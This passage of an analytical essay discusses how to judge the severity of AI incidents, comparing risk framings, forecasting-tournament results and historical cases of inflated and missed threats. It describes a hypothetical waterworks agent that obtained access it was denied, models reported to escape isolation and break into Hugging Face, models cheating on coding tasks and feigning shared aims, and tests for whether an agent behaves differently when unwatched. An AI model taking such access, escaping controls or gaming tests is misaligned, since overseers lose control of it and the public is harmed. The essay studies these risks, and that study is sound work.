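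On this comparison, an analyst should expect many further modest incidents in different parts of life, and perhaps never a large one. The analyst can then learn almost nothing from the severity of any one incident and has to watch trends instead. The waterworks failure is a poor fit because it was sudden and had an obvious cause. A slow decline in maintenance quality at utilities that rely on AI agents would fit much better.

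Bales aimed only to show that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately left out AI's benefits, including better cyber defence. The model therefore gives no base rate. Slow harms also give people time to respond, although they may not know what to respond to. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute how much harm social media has done. They expect AI's systemic harms to be very serious but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

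### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, is the main statement of the view that AI is comparable to electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable, but argue that it need not gain power as a result, because people decide what AI systems may do. In their view, organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with more important work. They also argue that companies that neglect safety tend to lose out. Cruise, a driverless car company, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

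They would therefore expect a first incident to cause local harm, followed by bad publicity, redesign and regulation. They compare AI accidents with those in nuclear power, where people near the plants bore the consequences and a backlash held the industry back in many countries. They regard deception by AI systems, which researchers have already observed, as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

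Catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, has been called a "speculative" risk, in the unusual sense that further research might show the risk to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Until then, 2% was the right number to use in deciding on precautions, so the example doesn't support ignoring speculative risks. Whether a risk is speculative in this sense doesn't determine how large it is in the meantime.

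The argument depends most heavily on systems failing early, while little is at stake. The waterworks utility followed the recommended path by letting the agent only draft work orders, but the agent obtained the rest of its access by itself. Real models have also gained access they were not given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face were still under internal evaluation and had got past the controls isolating them from the internet. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, told Scientific American that such tests had been routine for years but the models' capability had changed. A trial period offers less protection if a failure during the trial can affect the outside world.

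Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they concede that a company whose agent runs nearly every consumer device might do enormous damage before going out of business. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique, says these predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion matters for judging the size of the danger because the essay's confidence in human control rests partly on the absence of superhuman persuasion.

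The 2026 essay is about policy and replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he concluded that it isn't, because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. For Narayanan and Kapoor, how extraordinary an intervention is depends on how far it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They prefer investing in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Enforcers of nuclear non-proliferation could focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available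 models are only months behind the best ones.

The essay's historical evidence comes from computer security. "Fuzzers", programs that find flaws by feeding software unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they ended up mainly helping defenders. The essay admits that these transitions were painful, that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience. Building resilience is sound advice for waterworks, because an independent controller that refuses unsafe doses works no matter who sends the command. But resilience helps only with dangers a society can recover from, so the essay can't also show that all of AI's dangers are of that kind.

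### A capable adversary

People who fear the worst often compare advanced AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. The comparison suits a system that works against the people trying to restrain it, by seeking access they denied it, hiding what it did, or changing its methods after a repair. Of these, the waterworks agent only sought access it had been denied, and it did so to finish a maintenance task rather than to harm anyone. Its operators can also copy it, rerun it many times and examine its internals, whereas the mammals had no comparable way to study humans.

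If an adversary is improving, its visible failures come mostly from its early, clumsy attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, arguing that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a mistake that let people shut it down in time. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", where a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Any disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. The damage also won't grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

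If survivable incidents are about equally likely whether or not superintelligence would be fatal, then by Bayes' rule a long run of them should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. So AI's hundreds of failures without disaster wouldn't show that it is safe. They wouldn't make disaster more probable either, and neither would a year without incidents. The case for the danger has to come from theory or other evidence.

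Yudkowsky and Soares do count some events as warning signs, such as Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems and pretending to share their developers' aims. If seeing a sign raises the probability of danger, not seeing it has to lower the probability, because the two results must average out to the starting estimate:

P(danger) = P(sign) × P(danger | sign) + P(no sign) × P(danger | no sign)

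*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a numerical example. Alice puts the danger at 20%, thinks a certain sign has a 35% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't appear by then, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7%. It would be inconsistent to become more worried if the sign appeared but no less worried if it didn't.

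Evidence against the danger could come from how well developers understand a failure, but not from how much harm it did. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers can't explain their failures. It contrasts them with the engineers who investigated the fatal Apollo 1 fire. Those engineers identified probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and later succeeded in six of seven attempted Moon landings. If AI developers could find the cause of a failure, predict which other models share it, and fix it in a way that still works in a more capable model, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less worried.

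An audit that finds no fault could also become informative if researchers measured how often auditors miss faults. They can do this by training models to hide a known fault and seeing whether independent auditors find it. If auditors catch 90% of the planted faults and rarely raise false alarms, a clean audit is about ten times as likely for a sound model as for one with a hidden fault. This ratio applies only to faults like the planted ones, in models no better at hiding them than those in the trial.

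Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, expect mild failures followed by repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect mild failures while systems are weak. Both sides can therefore take the same mild incident as confirmation, so they need to look at something other than its severity.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would make people like these agree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

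The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online and in moderated video calls, and by the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out, not because of the debate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier, larger tournament also moved neither side materially.

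The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The figures below are group medians, so they aren't exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
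| AI kills large, increasing numbers of people in two events (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
| The same (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23.3% |
| Superforecasters as a group become much more worried | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |

The answer to the question about copying and evading shutdown would be among the most useful for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. The groups disagreed more deeply about how the world works. Sceptics expected change to be slow, thought it very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted long theoretical arguments.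 The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were close on the chance of some severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

The forecasts about deadly incidents are the most relevant to judging the size of the danger. The sceptics predicted that two escalating disasters would raise their estimate about thirteenfold, but only to near 1%. The concerned group predicted that they would become more worried when they spent ten minutes on the forecast, but less worried when they spent an hour. With more time, some of them may have considered that mass deaths would provoke a strong response, though the group was so small that the reversal could also be noise. Either way, even people who had studied the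 subject closely had no settled view on whether a deadly AI incident should make them more or less worried.

These numbers date from just after GPT-4's release and are weak evidence of what the same people would forecast now. Later rounds haven't shown which side to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the earlier tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

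The institute asked a new panel different questions in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Typical experts therefore expect a serious AI disaster but don't expect it to lead to a global one.

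### Observations that separate the comparisons

Both sides can reconcile a mild incident with their view, so an analyst learns more from how a failure develops afterwards. The expectations in this table are rough, but they differ enough to test.

| Comparison | With other developers | After a repair | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and security faults | Recurs where others share the code or the careless setup | Stops once engineers close the hole | No particular trend |
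| Accidents in coupled systems | Recurs at similar sites, whichever model they use | Returns in a different form | Grows with the number of connections |
| Harms that build up | Recurs as many small cases | Continues, since no single repair addresses the total | Grows mainly with use |
| Normal technology | Recurs at first, then declines as good practice spreads | Becomes rarer with each redesign | Declines, because buyers reject unreliable systems |
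| Capable adversary | Recurs even among developers who share little | Returns in a less visible form | Attempts succeed more often and fewer come to light |

Recurrence is the easiest of these to misjudge. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so the same failure at three companies is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. Companies may also not disclose failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites two incidents from May and June 2026, involving RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the Hugging Face incident, so a count made in July would have missed them.

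To test a repair, investigators have to vary the situation as well as repeat it. If the utility retrains its agent not to open old password files, they should check whether it now asks a colleague for the password or looks for an unlocked terminal. An agent that avoids only the exact act it was trained to avoid still has the underlying problem.

Developers need to count attempts and successes separately to see whether a danger grows as models become more capable. Suppose an older and a newer model each do 1,000 simulated maintenance jobs. The older model looks for a forbidden password 20 times and gets into the control system twice. The newer one looks 8 times and gets in 6 times. Attempts have fallen by more than half while break-ins have tripled, so a developer who counts only attempts will think the product is getting safer.

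The same test can also look for concealment if the researchers give the newer model reason to think that half of the jobs are unwatched. If being watched made no difference, all 8 attempts would fall in the unwatched half only about once in 256 trials. That result would be hard to explain as a software fault or a coupled-system accident, and should make the comparison with an adversary more plausible. The researchers would first have to make sure that the two halves were otherwise the same, because looser instructions in the unwatched jobs could produce the same pattern.

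## How security studies explains exaggerated and missed threats

Scholars of international security have studied how governments overestimate and underestimate dangers. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence available at the time supports, and threat deflation means presenting it as smaller. Most of the cases involve foreign states or terrorists, who can bluff and hide in ways that an ordinary software fault can't. But many of the mistakes were domestic, arising from how people collected, passed on and argued about evidence, and people who assess AI incidents can make the same ones.

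Research on exaggeration grew quickly after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, sort the explanations into four families. Realists argue that leaders are uncertain of other states' intentions, so they prepare for the worst and often overestimate the danger. Psychological explanations rest on biases, such as the tendency to attribute an opponent's hostile acts to character and one's own to circumstances. Scholars of domestic politics study which agencies, parties and lobbies gain from a frightening estimate. Constructivists argue that a nation's history and identity make some dangers easier to believe in than others. The remedy depends on the cause. Better intelligence helps if the problem is uncertainty, but it does little if officials pick whichever findings suit them.

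### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. For the next four years, many Americans believed the Soviets were building a dangerous lead in missiles. The US intelligence agencies gave their joint judgement in papers called National Intelligence Estimates, in which individual agencies could dissent. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four.

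| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |

In August 1960 the agencies wrote in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* that they couldn't positively identify any operational launching site apart from the test range. With so little evidence, they based their projections partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy projected 200 launchers, the director of central intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

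According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, several pressures pushed the numbers up. Soviet secrecy left room for guesswork, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that did not exist. President Eisenhower's opponents used leaked estimates. The armed services knew that the projections would affect their budgets, and the Air Force, which stood to gain from high numbers, gave the highest. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that the public debate compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department began giving Congress a probable Soviet number only in January 1960. That October, John F. Kennedy, then running for president, still predicted that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s.

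Poor information and Soviet bluffing probably explain why every ICBM estimate was too high, while self-interest helps explain why the Air Force's was the highest. The Army and Navy had no reason to help the Air Force win a bigger budget, yet their figure was still about twelve times too high. The same agencies estimated medium-range missiles more accurately. In August 1960 they expected 250 launchers by mid-1961, and a year later, with much better information, they put the number at 250 to 300.

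Satellite photographs largely settled the question, although analysts had to use them to show that a large missile force did not exist. According to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), by September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and they assumed each had eight launchers. A force of 160 launchers, well within the range forecast in February 1960, would have needed 20 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in the covered area, the probability of finding five or fewer would have been about 2%. The agencies still couldn't be certain, because two of the five were in places nobody had suspected. An AI company that has searched half its logs for stolen passwords can reason the same way, provided it chose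 that half at random.

### The case against Iraq

In 2002 and early 2003, George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was an urgent danger to the United States. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, compares the administration's claims with the evidence available at the time.

| What officials claimed | What the evidence then supported | What investigators found later |
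|---|---|---|
| Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and might soon have a bomb | The CIA thought Iraq needed at least four to eight years to make enough material; by March 2003 UN inspectors had seen no sign of a revived programme | No significant steps towards a weapon after 1998 |
| Iraq certainly had large stocks of chemical and biological weapons | Many experts thought active programmes likely, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons | No active programmes, and no stocks beyond old remnants |
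| Iraq was working with the terrorist group al-Qaeda | A captured al-Qaeda planner said its leaders had discussed working with Hussein and rejected the idea | No working partnership |

Kaufmann gives several reasons why public debate didn't expose the weak claims, as in theory it should have. Before 2002 most experts discussed Iraq as a threat to its neighbours and agreed that the United States could contain it. The administration shifted the debate to whether Hussein would attack Americans directly, a question on which few voters had settled views and the opposition was split. It also controlled the secret evidence. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, it released part of an intelligence estimate but held back forty caveats and dissents. Some of its main claims came from Iraqi exiles whose organisation wanted Hussein overthrown and received US money for information.

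Television networks gave critics little airtime. Of the 393 sources they quoted on Iraq during two weeks of early 2003, more than half were US officials, and only 4% were Americans expressing doubt. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had also made people more willing to believe that new ones would come. In one poll, 69% of Americans thought Iraq already had nuclear weapons.

Kaufmann blames officials rather than the intelligence agencies, but later inquiries found that the agencies had also made serious mistakes. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed them. Kaufmann also lists the CIA among those who doubted that Iraq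 had ordered aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the CIA had promoted this claim over the objections of Energy Department experts.

So analysts overestimated the danger, and officials then left out the doubts. Pfiffner likewise writes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that the administration "claimed unwarranted certainty" about ambiguous evidence.

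### Public fear after an attack

Exaggeration can also begin with a shock. In *The Dangers of Alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2015) uses the term "massive extrapolation" for treating a frightening event as the first of many when it may be an aberration. By 2002, intelligence sources were telling reporters that the United States contained 2,000 to 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives, but investigators found almost none. The FBI was reportedly following up more than 5,000 leads a day, and by Mueller's generous estimate only one in 10,000 had any substance.

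Officials kept a daily catalogue of these leads called the Threat Matrix, and nobody wanted to risk deleting an entry that turned out to be the next attack. One entry described a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States unless it paid blackmail money, based on an email that ended "MUHAHAHA" and demanded an absurd number of dollars.

Mueller (2023) argues in *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* that officials follow public fear more than they create it. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from zero the day before the September 11 attacks to 46% the day after, too quickly for any campaign to have persuaded them. The Iraq War fits this account only partly, because officials turned the fear the attacks had created towards Iraq. In the polls Kaufmann cites, support for an invasion fell from 74% in November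 2001 to about 50% in August 2002, then climbed to 66% after the administration began campaigning for war.

### Pearl Harbor and September 11

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examines why Japan's attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking about shipping in Panama, Manila and the ports of the American west coast, so the request was a less obvious warning then than it seems today. Wohlstetter called clues that point to the real danger "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading clues around them "noise". There were many signals of the attack, but each had other plausible explanations and they were spread across different agencies, so somebody would have had to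 piece them together to foresee it.

In late November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines and other places in Southeast Asia as likely targets. The Army's commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked the aircraft close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew detected the Japanese planes, but a lieutenant assumed they were American bombers due from California. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

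The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, described a similar failure in its 2004 report. The CIA had learned that two al-Qaeda members could enter the country. An FBI agent in Phoenix had written a memo about suspicious students at flight schools, and agents in Minnesota had detained a man whose flying lessons worried his instructors. Nobody put these facts together in time, and most threat reports that summer pointed to targets abroad. The commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It advised agencies to work out in advance how a surprise attack might unfold and which signs would come first. An analyst looking for a few specified signs is less likely to miss them among thousands of others.

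### The Israeli estimate of 1973

Israeli military intelligence had watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies mass on the borders before they attacked on October 6, 1973, so noise doesn't explain Israel's surprise. Its analysts assumed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. This assumption, known as "the conception", came from good sources and had worked before. In May 1973, when others feared a war and the army took expensive precautions, the head of military intelligence correctly judged that war was unlikely. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided in late 1972 to stop waiting for those aircraft or missiles.

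At the start of October 1973, Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an annual exercise. Then the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Egypt and Syria, which an exercise did not explain. On October 5 the analysts listed many signs of an attack but still rated the probability of war as low. A warning from a highly placed Egyptian source arrived that night, too late for a full mobilisation. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

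Some invented numbers show how the conception kept the evidence from changing the estimate. Suppose an analyst began with a 2% chance of war that week. Troops also gather for exercises, so the build-up might have been only twice as likely if war was coming as if it wasn't. The Soviet Union had little reason to fly families out before an exercise, so the evacuation might have been 20 times as likely. If the two signs were independent, they would raise the probability to about 45%. An analyst who treated the conception as certain wouldn't raise it at all, because they would assume every sign had an innocent explanation.

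Managers at the waterworks might have assumed that the agent couldn't change the chlorine dose because it had no password. That was true when they installed it, but stopped being true when somebody left a password in an old file.

### Why the failures recur

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts doubted that any reform could end such surprises, because evidence is usually ambiguous and reforms have side effects. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against every conclusion, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. In a passage that Pfiffner quotes, Betts attributed the crucial mistakes most often to the leaders who receive the finished analysis, and seldom to the people who collect raw information.

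The American response to terrorism illustrates the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. Before September 2001, agencies failed to pursue important leads, and afterwards they chased thousands of worthless ones. If an agency lowers its threshold for alarm but has the same evidence, it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. It needs better evidence to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

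Leaders can also recognise a threat and fail to respond. Randall Schweller calls this "underbalancing" in *Unanswered Threats* (2006), and one of his examples is Britain and France's slow reaction to Nazi Germany in the 1930s. He expects a weak response when leaders disagree about the danger or the remedy, when they or their society are deeply divided, or when the government might fall if it asked for sacrifices. Inaction is therefore poor evidence of what leaders believe. A government that does nothing after an AI incident may think the danger is small, or it may be unable to agree on a law.

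### A test that avoids hindsight

It is easy to call a threat exaggerated or missed once everyone knows the outcome. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 1,000 unrelated dangers a 5% chance. About 950 never materialise, and critics can call those warnings exaggerated. The other 50 do, and investigators can ask why the forecasters gave them only 5%.

Scholars then add to the problem by picking famous cases. Mueller writes that every foreign threat Americans have come to accept as significant in recent decades was exaggerated, but a list of such threats leaves out the ones people overlooked. Mueller concedes that Western countries underestimated Hitler's Germany and notes that the Taliban caused little alarm in the United States before September 2001.

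Many realists, according to Thrall and Cramer, doubt that anyone can say which estimates were implausible at the time. Kaufmann offers a partial answer, with four signs of inflation that don't depend on the outcome. Each has a natural counterpart for deflation, which gives a test that works in both directions:

| Question, using only the evidence of the day | Sign of inflation | Sign of deflation |
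|---|---|---|
| Is the estimate within the range that informed people with no stake found plausible? | It is above the range | It is below the range |
| How did its authors settle unrelated uncertainties? | Always towards the worst case | Always towards the harmless case |
| Did they hold all evidence to one standard? | They accepted weak signs of danger and rejected stronger signs of safety | They accepted weak signs of safety and rejected stronger signs of danger |
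| Is the argument circular? | Hostile aims prove the weapons exist, and the weapons prove the hostile aims | War is unlikely, so the troops must be exercising, and since they are exercising, war is unlikely |

The question about unrelated uncertainties can be a powerful test. If an honest analyst would settle on the worst case one time in three, the chance of doing so on all six of six unrelated questions is 1 in 729.

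To apply the test to an AI incident, a reviewer needs a file of evidence with nothing added after a fixed date, and claims that state a probability. The reviewer should also judge people's beliefs separately from the certainty they expressed. In the Iraq case, the belief that Hussein probably had chemical weapons passes, but the claim to know it for certain fails. The claims about al-Qaeda fail outright. The missile estimates do fairly well because they stated how little the analysts knew and included the dissents, though the Army had good reason to complain that negative evidence was neglected. The Israeli estimate of October 5 fails because it understated the threat.

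Pearl Harbor is a harder case. American officials expected Japan to attack in Southeast Asia, and it did so within hours of bombing Hawaii. An estimate can pass the test and still leave people unprepared for a disaster. In 2001, too, the CIA's leaders warned repeatedly of a major attack, so "deflation" describes the government's response better than it describes their estimates.

For AI, the hardest part is finding informed people with no stake. Many of those who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them, and many others work for organisations founded to warn about them. A reviewer can look for judgements that people with opposite interests agree on, but both groups may share blind spots.

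### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Computer security experts have had a similar argument since at least 1991, when the consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers could derail trains, contaminate the water supply of major cities and shut down much of the power grid.

By then the idea already had critics. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared such warnings to the case for the Iraq War, because in both cases officials relied on secret evidence, and agencies and contractors stood to gain. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that computer attacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion rather than war. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Sean Lawson objected that the scenarios assume society collapses when its infrastructure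 fails. Research on blackouts, wartime bombing and natural disasters suggests that people usually cope.

Ten years after Panetta's speech, no computer attack had killed anywhere near as many people as the attack on Pearl Harbor. But hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015, and in 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. The critics were right to doubt the scenario of a single crippling attack, but anyone who dismissed the whole subject as hype would have been unprepared for NotPetya.

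The lack of an attack doesn't prove that Panetta exaggerated, since better defences may have helped to prevent one. A fairer criticism is that he described what attackers could do without saying how likely it was, and critics could have pointed this out on the day he spoke. The public debate about the missile gap had the same fault.

### AI as a security issue

Political scientists call it "securitization" when someone persuades an audience that something threatens its survival and therefore justifies exceptional measures. The persuasion can work whether or not the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts about AI by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In the government texts, officials who use the language of threat name an adversary and call for urgent, extraordinary action, while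 those who use the language of risk describe possible harms and propose preventing them through ordinary regulation. Across all the texts, the researchers' labels for regulation and risk appeared together 66 times, and those for regulation and adversary only once.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management leads to more cooperative and lasting policy. Their counts can't show how common alarm about AI is, because they looked for government documents that already discussed security or risk. The counts also don't measure whether the alarm is justified. But the distinction helps explain why people can agree on an incident's size and disagree about what to do. Officials who describe the waterworks failure as a weakness that China could exploit are likely to want secrecy and speed, while those who describe it as a hazard of badly supervised software are more likely to want inspections.

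Alarm about one danger can also make people play down another. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risks to replace established safety limits with weaker ones of their own. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the routine risks of life. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks but not decide which are acceptable. A government that fears falling behind China may accept unreliable AI in its weapons, overestimating the threat from its rival and underestimating the risk of accidents.

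This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't fit everyone who warns of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier AI development, which would hardly speed up the military use of AI. A bad motive for raising a danger also doesn't show that the danger is small.

### Criti-hype

*You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), an essay by the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, makes a related complaint about critics who accept an industry's claims about its own power but call the results terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". For example, some critics of social media believed advertising companies' boasts that they could steer people's behaviour, and then condemned the companies for it. Such critics give the industry free publicity and draw attention away from duller problems that already exist.

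The idea is a useful reminder to check where a claim of dangerous capability came from. A journalist who reports that a model is frighteningly powerful only because the company selling it says so has added no evidence. But a claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true. If a company would be just as likely to call its model dangerous whether or not it was, then under Bayes' rule the statement should leave the estimate of the danger unchanged. Someone who lowers the estimate because the company stands to gain is also making a mistake. Vinsel was writing in 2021, and AI systems have since done many things that would have sounded like sales talk then.

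### Who gains from high and low estimates

Accusations of hype and denial, like those that followed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, usually assume that each group's interests point one way. Most groups have reasons to err in both directions:

| Group | Reasons to estimate high | Reasons to estimate low |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Powerful models attract investors and staff; strict rules may burden smaller rivals more | Lawsuits, regulation and nervous customers |
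| Critics of AI companies | Dramatic harms attract readers and funding | They earn a reputation by exposing hype, and fear of future dangers may distract from present harms |
| Officials | The public blames them for a disaster they failed to prevent; larger budgets | Hopes for economic growth; fear of falling behind other countries; no settled response to offer |
| Campaigners for AI safety | Alarm brings attention, donations and political support | False alarms cost them credibility, and extreme claims can drive away allies |

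People can respond to these incentives without being cynical. Freedman (2004) notes in *War in Iraq* that leaders have long overstated danger when preparing the public for sacrifice. Some of those leaders sincerely believed in the danger. An engineer who has spent years on a product may just as sincerely think its failures are minor.

The pressure on officials can reverse after a disaster. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller quotes, wrote of counterterrorism that "the political incentives here work only one way". If no attack comes, a politician who supported more security can say it worked, and if one comes, they can ask for more. A politician who tried to spend less gets the blame for any later attack. Those incentives were much weaker before September 2001, when hardly any voters were thinking about terrorism. Officials may therefore tend to underestimate the danger of a kind of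 AI disaster that has never happened, and to overestimate it after the first one.

Knowing someone's incentives helps most when they speak against their own interests. A campaigner who calls an incident minor, or a company that reports a fault likely to drive away customers, deserves more attention than one who says what their interests would predict. A company's announcement that its model broke through its controls is harder to interpret, because the company is admitting a failure and advertising the model's abilities at the same time.

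## How the first accidents of other technologies were judged

Officials who judge an accident or outbreak in its first days have few facts, some of them wrong, even though such events can't deliberately mislead them. The officials fill the gaps with what they know about whichever earlier event seems most similar.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, some pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty minutes. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve was shut, and a misleading water gauge led them to cut back the emergency pumps. In its first statement, the utility predicted that the plant would be out of service for about a week, according to the historian J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004). The reactor never ran again,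 and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

Estimates of the damage kept rising as engineers got a better look at the reactor core:

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 2–15% of the core damaged, with little or no melting |
| 1982 (first camera) | Rubble and a large void at the top of the core; the company still thought the fuel hadn't melted |
| 1985 | At least some fuel melted |
| 1987 | About 70% damaged, 35–45% melted |
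| 1988 | About half melted |

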